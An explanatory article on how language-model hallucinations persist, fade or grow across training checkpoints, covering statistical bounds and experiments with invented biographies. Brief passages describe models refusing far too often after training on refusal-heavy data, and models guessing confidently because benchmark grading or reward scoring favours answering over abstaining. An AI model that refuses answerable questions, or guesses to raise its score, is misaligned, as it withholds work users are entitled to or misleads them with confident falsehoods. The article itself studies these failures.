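# Does Further Training Remove Hallucinations? How Language-Model Errors Persist, Fade or Grow over Later Training Steps

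## What counts as a hallucination and how its persistence is measured

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, a program that learns to predict text, presents as fact. Chatbots built on these models tend to give wrong answers in the same even tone as right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

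Researchers define hallucination differently. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as an untrue answer that a model gives confidently. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes logical contradictions and content fabricated without reliable grounding. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only wrong answers to questions that the model got right before fine-tuning. Two studies that both report a rise in hallucinations may therefore be counting different things.

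A developer whose model hallucinates has to decide whether to keep training it. Suppose a model being adapted to a company's support questions starts to invent product names after the first pass through the examples. The developer can train further in the hope that the model hasn't finished learning, stop and keep the current version, or change the training data. The usual rules of thumb don't settle the choice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends one or two more passes when a model follows its training data too loosely, and one or two fewer when its outputs become less varied than expected, but neither rule covers false answers.

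### What a training step changes

Developers train a model in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model was first pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), learning to predict the next token in web pages, academic papers and other documents. Two much shorter stages followed, one on a 100-billion-token mix chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine more. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example questions with the desired answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The final step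 was reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes the higher-scored ones more likely. The model is therefore exposed to most of its facts before post-training and learns how to answer people during post-training, although the 100-billion-token mix already contained instructions and worked reasoning.

Within a stage, training is measured in steps. In each step, the training program computes how badly the model predicts a batch of examples (or, in reinforcement learning, how well its outputs scored). It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the result. One full pass through the data is an epoch. Because the same parameters serve many facts, a step that fixes one answer can worsen another. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment, and any claim that an error persisted depends on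 comparing at least two checkpoints.

Developers don't always have the checkpoint they need. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service that saves one at the end of each epoch, for the case where a model improves early and then merely memorises its examples, but keeps only the last three. In a ten-epoch run, the version from epoch two has gone by the time anyone looks for it. (OpenAI is now winding the service down.)

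Prediction training is meant to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A falling loss roughly indicates growing accuracy in spelling or grammar, but it can mislead about facts. Suppose that early in pretraining, a model continues "She was born on" with gibberish. Later it learns that a date belongs there, but not which date belongs to whom, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Its loss on the date has fallen to ln 365, about 5.9, while its output has changed from obvious nonsense to a well-formed date that is wrong 364 times in 365.

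Real checkpoints follow a similar course. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that the open model Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, then produced more correct facts and more false ones with further training. Fine-tuning can create a wider gap between how well a model fits its training data and how accurately it answers new questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs, by which point it reproduced all of its training answers. It typically did best on separate test questions after only 5 to 10 epochs.

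### Never learned, lost, or learned wrong

False answers that look alike at the end of training can have different histories, and the history bears on the remedy.

Often the model never learned the fact. To test for this, Gekhman and colleagues gave PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and took the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each set. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. In EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions about people, places and works, 36% of the facts were unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the dataset's answer was Hubbard County. For another 17% of the facts, the top answer was always wrong but a random sample was sometimes right, so there is no sharp line between facts the model never learned and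 facts it learned weakly.

A model can also lose a fact it once knew. Detecting this requires testing the model before training as well as after. Kaplan and colleagues therefore selected questions that the model answered correctly under every prompt, kept some of them out of the fine-tuning data, and tested those repeatedly during training. However, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) caution in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a model whose answer changes from right to wrong may still hold the knowledge in its parameters but fail to retrieve it.

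Training itself also teaches some falsehoods. These can come from the training text, since any large corpus contains errors and half-truths, or from the model's own output. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but writes in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona. The correct answer earns a reward for the whole output, including the false claim. Atmakuru and Goyal track individual claims like this one across checkpoints and measure how much more often the model selects them at later checkpoints.

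More training on good text can supply a missing fact if the text contains it. It works poorly for a lost fact if the same training displaced it, and a learned falsehood should only get stronger while it stays in the data or keeps being rewarded. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) sorts causes by stage, into pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helps in finding where errors enter. But knowing the stage doesn't identify which of these three problems occurred, because a single run of supervised fine-tuning could expose an old gap, displace a known fact and teach a new falsehood.

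### What it means for errors to persist

"The model still hallucinates" can mean that it repeats a particular wrong answer (an individual error), that the share of its answers that are false has not changed (the hallucination rate), or that it still answers when it lacks the information to do so (the guessing habit). DeepSeek-V3 showed the guessing habit without repeating an individual error when it answered the birthday question three times and gave a different date each time.

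Two checkpoints can have the same error rate but make different errors. Suppose a developer asks checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 300 wrong. The questions B gets wrong could be partly or entirely different from the ones A gets wrong.

| | Right at B | Wrong at B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right at A | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong at A | 100 | 200 | 300 |
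| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The hallucination rate is 30% both before and after training, even though training corrected 100 of the 300 original errors and broke 100 answers that had been right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) calculates the change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N percentage points, where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of questions. The change here is zero, as it would be if no answers had changed, or if training had fixed all 300 errors and made 300 new ones. Telling these cases apart requires a question-by-question record. The rate of lost answers depends on the denominator. Harmon and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives 10% here, while *Self-Preservation in Language Models* divides by the answers that were right to begin with, which gives 14.3%.

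Offsetting gains and losses of this kind occur in practice, at least on reasoning problems. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared OpenR1-Qwen-7B with the model it was fine-tuned from. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, rose from 42.5% to 56.6%. But the fine-tuned model failed some problems that the original had solved, amounting to 9.2% of the whole set, so it must have newly solved about 23%. Recall of facts may behave differently.

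If the model at checkpoint B abstains (says "I don't know") on 150 of the 300 questions it would get wrong, its hallucination rate halves, from 30% to 15%. It still gets 700 questions right and has learned no new facts. This may still be a large improvement for a user, but it comes from the model guessing less often.

The example assumes the best case, in which the model abstains only where it would have been wrong. If it declined 150 questions at random, it would decline about 105 that it could have answered correctly, leaving about 255 errors among 850 answers. That is 30%, the same error rate as before. With well-aimed abstention, the rate is 150 in 850, or 17.6%. The error rate among attempted answers therefore shows whether the model is declining the right questions, which the error rate among all questions does not.

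OpenAI published figures with this pattern for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Errors fell by almost two thirds, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from about 76% to 54%, so the newer model's abstentions were better than random. The models are separate products, not checkpoints of one training run, so the change can't be attributed to any particular training.

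### The measures and what they miss

Much of the evidence on factual errors comes from short questions that researchers mark by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer. This needs no human judge. It penalises correct answers in unexpected wording, although Gekhman and colleagues checked their results against a looser measure of word overlap and found close agreement. It also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a fabrication, so a model that stops guessing gets no credit. One answer per question is also a small sample, because the answer can vary with the prompt. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, PaLM 2-S answered Belmopan after some sets of worked examples and Punta Gorda, which is correct, after others. A developer who changed the prompt between checkpoints could therefore record a fact as lost when it wasn't.

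Automatic marking depends on the model answering in the expected format, which fine-tuning can change. Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs and found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. The marking counted these answers as forgotten knowledge.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. If the 1,000 questions above had four options each, and the model either knew an answer or guessed evenly, as Harmon and colleagues assume, 300 wrong answers would imply about 100 lucky ones, because a guess fails three times for each time it succeeds. The model would then really know 600 answers. To estimate how many of the right-to-wrong changes are due to chance, they multiply the share of lucky answers at A (10%) by the share of wrong answers at B (30%). The result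 is 3% of the questions, so they subtract 30 from the 100 apparent losses.

The correction may well be too small. If the model knows the same 600 answers at both checkpoints and guesses afresh on the other 400, then about 400 × ¼ × ¾ = 75 answers will go from right to wrong by luck, and another 75 from wrong to right, with no change in what the model knows. (A model that tends to repeat its guesses would show fewer changes.) Luck affects counts taken over many checkpoints even more. Li and colleagues saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, the final version answered 33.8% of the questions correctly, but 74.7% had been answered correctly at some checkpoint. Eight independent guesses among four options would include the right answer at least once 90% of the time, so it is hard to know how much of that 41-point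 gap reflects knowledge the model once had.

Researchers can also track a particular falsehood with multiple-choice questions, by including the false claim among the options and recording whether the model picks it. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a claim from a list differs from producing it without being shown it. They base their argument on the change in how often the model picks a claim, compared with the change for false claims that received no training signal.

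Researchers also track the probability that the model assigns to the text of the false claim, which is closer to what it would write unprompted. Probabilities can reveal changes that graded answers miss. The model in the earlier example knows nothing about birthdays and gives every day equal probability, so its loss on the date is 5.9. Suppose that after more training it puts 90% on one arbitrary day for each stranger. When forced to answer, it is still right one time in 365, so its exact-match score doesn't change, but its average loss rises to about 8.2. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) treats a loss above the level of complete ignorance as a sign of overconfidence about people who were absent from the training data. But a false claim can become a hundred times more probable and still be too improbable ever to appear in an answer. The measured probability also covers only one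 wording of a claim that the model could phrase in many ways.

The abstention rate most directly measures a model's habit of guessing, but it requires a test that records abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* does this by sorting answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The rate alone can't show whether a model is cautious or useless, because a model that declines every question scores 100%. Training can push a model far toward that extreme. In its fine-tuning advice, OpenAI warns that if 60% of the replies in a data set are refusals when only 5% should be, the resulting model will probably refuse far too often.

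Sampling error affects all of these figures. With 1,000 questions and 200 answers switching between hallucinated and not hallucinated, as in the table, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. If the developer with the invented product names sees the rate drop from 30% to 28% after another epoch, the drop is within that margin and doesn't yet show that the epoch helped.

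## What statistical theory says further training can and cannot remove

A model can't reliably state a birthday that its training text never mentions, and more training on the same text won't supply it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that if a pretrained model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, its hallucination rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. In 2025, they and two colleagues generalised the theorem and argued that the way models are graded explains why later stages of training don't remove these hallucinations.

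### The seen-once bound

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. One example, from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 17 < 252395, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there.

Facts that appear only once in a training text indicate how much the text has missed. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthdays it mentions only once, then about a fifth of the next mentions from the same source should concern somebody new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

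The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to a model's statements by grouping them according to the probability the model gives them, then comparing each group's total probability with its frequency in real text. Since a fifth of real birthday mentions concern people who don't appear in the training data, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output consists of birthdays that weren't in that data. The model has no information to separate the true ones from the false ones. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of that fifth is false.

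The exact bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ M − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Mis is the miscalibration, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number s is defined so that there are at least e^s plausible falsehoods for each fact. The last term allows for sampling error and is about 0.006 for a million documents and δ = 1%.

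Kalai and Vempala assume an ideal world in which documents are independent, none contains a falsehood or more than one fact, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They concede that real text, with several facts to a document, might allow a lower rate. They also construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than M, so under these assumptions nobody can prove a much higher floor. (Their model memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements, which would make it useless for anything else.)

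The bound is weaker than it looks for birthdays. With only 364 falsehoods per fact and δ = 1%, the third term is about 0.82, which wipes out an M of 20%. Kalai and colleagues repaired this in 2025 with a version for questions and answers, which also allows "I don't know" as a response. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that get an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, so min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The letter δ now stands for a calibration gap, defined below.

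Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but this is a fair summary of the bound only for very large amounts of text. With 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, which leaves 18% minus the calibration gap. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts 12 points, and the floor drops below 8%.

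The 20% singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 800 mentions in the example above concerned 40 celebrities, the 200 people who appear once would be 83% of everyone named. The error rate likewise assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people would probably see far more errors than 20%. The errors also needn't concern those 200 people, since a model could memorise all their birthdays and still reach the bound by inventing birthdays for people who aren't in the training text.

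### From generating text to judging it

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive the seen-once bound from a more general result that covers errors of any kind. They show that any model that generates text can also be used to classify texts as valid or invalid. If it classifies them badly, it must also generate errors.

Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. To turn the model into a judge, accept a text as valid if its probability under p̂ exceeds 1/|E|, and otherwise reject it. Half of the judge's test items come from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The share that it gets wrong is err_iiv, for "is it valid".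 Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of texts that the judge accepts. This δ is the calibration gap: the difference between how much probability the model gives to the accepted texts and how often they really occur.

In the proof, errors and valid texts each make up half the test, so 2 × err_iiv is the share of errors the judge accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. Every accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the first share is no larger than the model's total probability on accepted errors. The second share is at most the model's total probability on rejected texts, plus δ. At most |V| of the rejected texts are valid, and each of these has probability no greater than 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors, and the model's probabilities on accepted and rejected errors add up to err. Therefore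 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

In the earlier example, the model gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies every true date but no errors, which makes err_iiv one half. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. If "I don't know" counts as valid alongside the true date, |V|/|E| is 2/364, and the bound puts the model's error rate at 99.5% or more. Its actual error rate is 99.7%.

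The reduction is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers fail, and training helps with some of the causes but not others. Spelling follows patterns that a good model learns. Errors in letter counting arise because the model is poorly suited to the task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got 1. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 is a better model for counting, assuming that the two had similar training data. A birthday that doesn't appear in the training data follows no pattern that either model could learn. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training helps with falsehoods copied from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

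### How later training can get under the bound

More passes over the same text don't lower the bound, because it applies to any algorithm that learns from the N examples, however many times it reads them. New text can lower it, because a second, independent mention takes a fact out of the seen-once class. New documents can also supply a birthday that was missing altogether.

But new documents also introduce people the model hasn't seen before. Suppose a developer doubles the birthday examples from 100 million to 200 million, and the number of singletons, people whose birthday appears exactly once, rises from 20 million to 40 million. The singleton rate is still 20%, even though the model may have corrected many individual errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that this often happens with power-law data, where the fraction of entities that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection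 grows. The theorems bound a rate, so they don't imply that any particular false date will survive from one checkpoint to the next.

For facts that usually appear several times in the training data, the theory gives no reason for errors to persist. Kalai and Vempala put the titles of books and articles in this group, since authors and indexes list them in many places. They suggest that invented references have another cause, such as limits on what the model can store, and that changes to pretraining might fix them.

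The remaining way to lower the bound is to widen the calibration gap. Pretraining keeps this gap small. Whenever the gap is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by some common factor would reduce the loss, and training tends to make that change. Later stages can pursue other goals, which may widen the gap. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know", although its training text answers 90% of the questions, has a calibration gap of 0.9. That is too large for the bound to require any errors, and the model never hallucinates. A more useful version would answer from a database, do sums with a calculator and abstain on everything else. Because such models are possible, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except in base models, which have had only pretraining.

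Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text isn't enough to remove hallucinations, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model may learn to abstain about as often as people do in the text, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 are consistent with this, though they cover only multiple-choice questions. They show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

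Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on these quantities. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the previous one, and trained them on 10,000 statements about films. By changing how often each fact recurred, they raised the seen-once share from 0% to 100%, and hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. At a seen-once share of 100%, the theorem would require nearly 100% hallucination from a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration rose with the seen-once share. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, so the experiment supports the direction of the relationship more than its size.

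Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, with a seen-once share of about 28%, ordinary training kept reducing errors on prompted questions, but the share of false statements in freely generated biographies stayed high. Late in another run, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%, but errors on prompted questions stopped falling. They attribute the drop in hallucination to a shift of probability towards high-confidence facts. On this account, the model generates fewer false statements because it produces those facts more often, which does little to help a user who asks about other people.

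The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. T5 first encodes its input and then decodes an answer, whereas GPT-2, like most current chatbots, has only a decoder. In GPT-2 the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8–10%. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so it wasn't a wholly outside check on their theorem.)

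### Why grading may keep models guessing

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests use a scoring rule such as exact match, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

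Now let an error cost three points. The same model gains 1 × 0.6 and loses 3 × 0.4, for an average of −0.6, and it should abstain. In general, if an error costs L points, answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of two for this threshold, but its own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives three.)

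Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give an abstention partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination. Even a small penalty for errors can change how models rank. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini answers 24 of every 100 questions correctly and 75 incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly. If a correct answer earns one point, o4-mini, the older model, scores higher when errors carry no penalty but lower when each error loses more than about 0.04 points.

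This arithmetic gives the best strategy for a test-taker, and Kalai and colleagues call its proof trivial. Their claim about training is harder to establish. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the effect is. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they grant that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. If those scores favour confident, fluent answers over accurate ones, the incentive acts directly on the model's parameters during training, rather than through developers' choices based on benchmarks.

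The 2026 paper includes an experiment on incentives. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard had the model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer watching only accuracy would have dropped it. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. Under these rules the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.)

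Telling the models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment supports the claim about which techniques developers would adopt, but it involved no training, so it does not show whether training against such scores reduces guessing. Other researchers have tested that by rewarding abstention directly.

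### Errors despite knowing the facts

Neither the seen-once bound nor the grading argument explains why a model that has the relevant facts can still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using 2,925 questions. Each question described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people and added one decisive fact that ruled out one of them. One example describes a physicist who could be Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, but states that he did not formulate special relativity. A model might still pick Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. Two separate questions tested whether the model had the decisive fact about each person.

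Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Across the models and settings, 36% to 80% of errors came in cases where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting, the figure was 61%. Cases where the model got both separate questions wrong never made up more than 5.5% of errors. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

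Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in the pretraining text and override the decisive fact. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they had no access to that text. As a rough check, they measured each scientist's fame, using data such as Wikipedia page views. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They conclude that the errors come from particular associations between people and their awards, fields or institutions, which they could not count.

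These results don't contradict the theorems, which set a minimum for errors and allow more from other causes. Hu and colleagues also left missing knowledge and abstention out of their tests. Their results are still evidence against treating the seen-once bound as a general explanation of hallucination, and they suggest that a good part of the problem can be corrected without new facts. When the models reasoned more before answering, with no further training, Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

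## Factual errors during training from scratch

The theorems limit how accurate a finished model can be, but they don't describe when its errors appear during training or what happens to them later. To study that, researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts, so they know exactly what each model has read and how often.

*How do language models learn facts?*, by Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind, trains models on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The attributes are chosen at random, so none can be guessed from the others. To write a biography, a program picks a sentence pattern for each attribute, fills in the details and shuffles the six sentences. For each person, it uses 20 patterns per attribute in training and saves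 five for testing, so a model can't pass the test by memorising sentences.

The model was a small transformer (the design behind most chatbots) with eight layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. It trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 differently worded biographies per person.

### Confident errors arrive with knowledge

Learning went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which answers are possible, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. Its loss then matched that of an ideal model that predicts answers from how common each one is, with no information about any individual. Given the number of possible cities, dates and so on, this loss was about 6.8 per attribute. In the second phase, the loss stayed at this level and accuracy stayed near zero. The length of this plateau was almost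 proportional to the number of people in the data. In the third phase, the model learned which attributes belong to whom, and accuracy rose.

Transformers use a mechanism called attention to select the earlier words that bear on the next one. While accuracy was flat during the plateau, the model came to attend more to the person's name when it was about to state an attribute. To test whether this change mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from saved versions of an already trained model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began to learn about individuals straight away. A developer who tested factual recall only during the plateau would wrongly conclude that more training was useless.

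The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. It could only guess about them, but shortly after the plateau it became more confident in its guesses. It began to put high probability on particular wrong answers, which raised its loss on these people above 6.8, the level of complete ignorance. These confident errors appeared at the same time as correct answers about people in the training data.

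Zucchet and colleagues also tried enlarging the population as training went on, and it made no significant difference. With a fixed population, almost every biography after the first few thousand steps describes someone who appeared earlier in training, so the model is hardly ever penalised for confident predictions about unfamiliar people. Real pretraining text keeps introducing new people, so the original result could have been an artefact of the fixed population.

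The model's predictions were still less confident for people who weren't in its training data than for people who were. In principle, the model could abstain when its confidence is low, but the biographies contain no examples of abstaining for it to learn from.

### New facts displace old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new people. Learning about them took much longer. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Even when the loss on the original people had risen almost to the level expected without any knowledge of them, the model still answered some questions about them correctly.

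Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, helped the model recover some of the lost facts and reduced the final damage, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. A developer who uses replay and tests the model after a few hundred steps may therefore see it near its worst. In other runs, which switched from one group of people to another without replay, performance on earlier groups sometimes improved again after the initial drop when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was low. This suggests that the model still stored some of the facts in a weakened form.

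Further training caused errors when the facts were new, but it corrected errors about facts that had appeared too rarely in earlier training. In this experiment, the initial training data contained roughly 11 biographies of each of 120,000 people, and eight times as many of each of 8,000 "celebrities". After this training, the model got about half of the less frequent people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on those same people raised this to nearly 70%, with no sudden collapse.

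The attention patterns that retrieve facts stayed almost unchanged during fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that the collapse comes from disrupting these patterns while the facts stay intact. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a tiny network with 256 hidden units and no attention to match each of 8,192 random keys to one of 30 values. When it learned new pairs, its performance on the old pairs dropped in much the same way, and replay gave the same limited help.

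The tiny network shows that this kind of damage doesn't require attention, and the stable attention patterns suggest that attention didn't cause it in the transformer either. The damage is therefore likely to be in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which store associations. However, the attention evidence is only correlational, and most of the study's experiments used a single training run per setting.

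### Facts that are stored but out of reach

The varied wording of these biographies is essential. Zucchet and colleagues adapted their method from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which found that without such variation, a model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it.

In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1", Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models could predict the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but after fine-tuning they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies.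 A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times also failed.

Varying the text helped far more than repeating it:

| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
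| Five different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had seen only one version, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time just after the person's name, but almost always at the word before the employer. The model had apparently tied the employer to the sentences that came before it ("born on this date, studied at this university") rather than to the name, so a question that gives only the name doesn't retrieve it. When the model had seen five shuffled wordings, the classifiers identified all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

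To a user, the model seems never to have learned the fact, but the fact is stored in its parameters. More passes over the same text don't correct such an error, and fine-tuning on questions about other people barely helps. Whether a model can state a fact therefore depends only partly on how many times the fact occurs in the training text, which is what the seen-once bound counts.

Real models are probably less affected than this experiment suggests, because web text describes well-known people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on several varied biographies of some people also improved accuracy on people who had only one. Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with a single biography per person.

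### How facts fade between encounters

Invented biographies are much simpler than web text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to real pretraining. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo, an early predecessor of Olmo 3, and continued pretraining on the original data, adding passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct completion of test sentences.

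The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then declined as it trained on other text. If the passage came up again soon enough, the new gain added to what remained of the last one. Chang and colleagues conclude that models learn facts during pretraining through many small gains, each followed by some forgetting.

They measured forgetting by R(t), the share of the total gain that remains t steps after its last peak, and found that it fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

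R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line they fit is logarithmic. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. In the checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, *a* for the exact sentences was 0.25 after verbatim repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. For reworded sentences, the values were 0.25 and 0.23, and the difference disappeared in the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Paraphrasing seems to slow forgetting, but it matters much less in this experiment than in Allen-Zhu and Li's.

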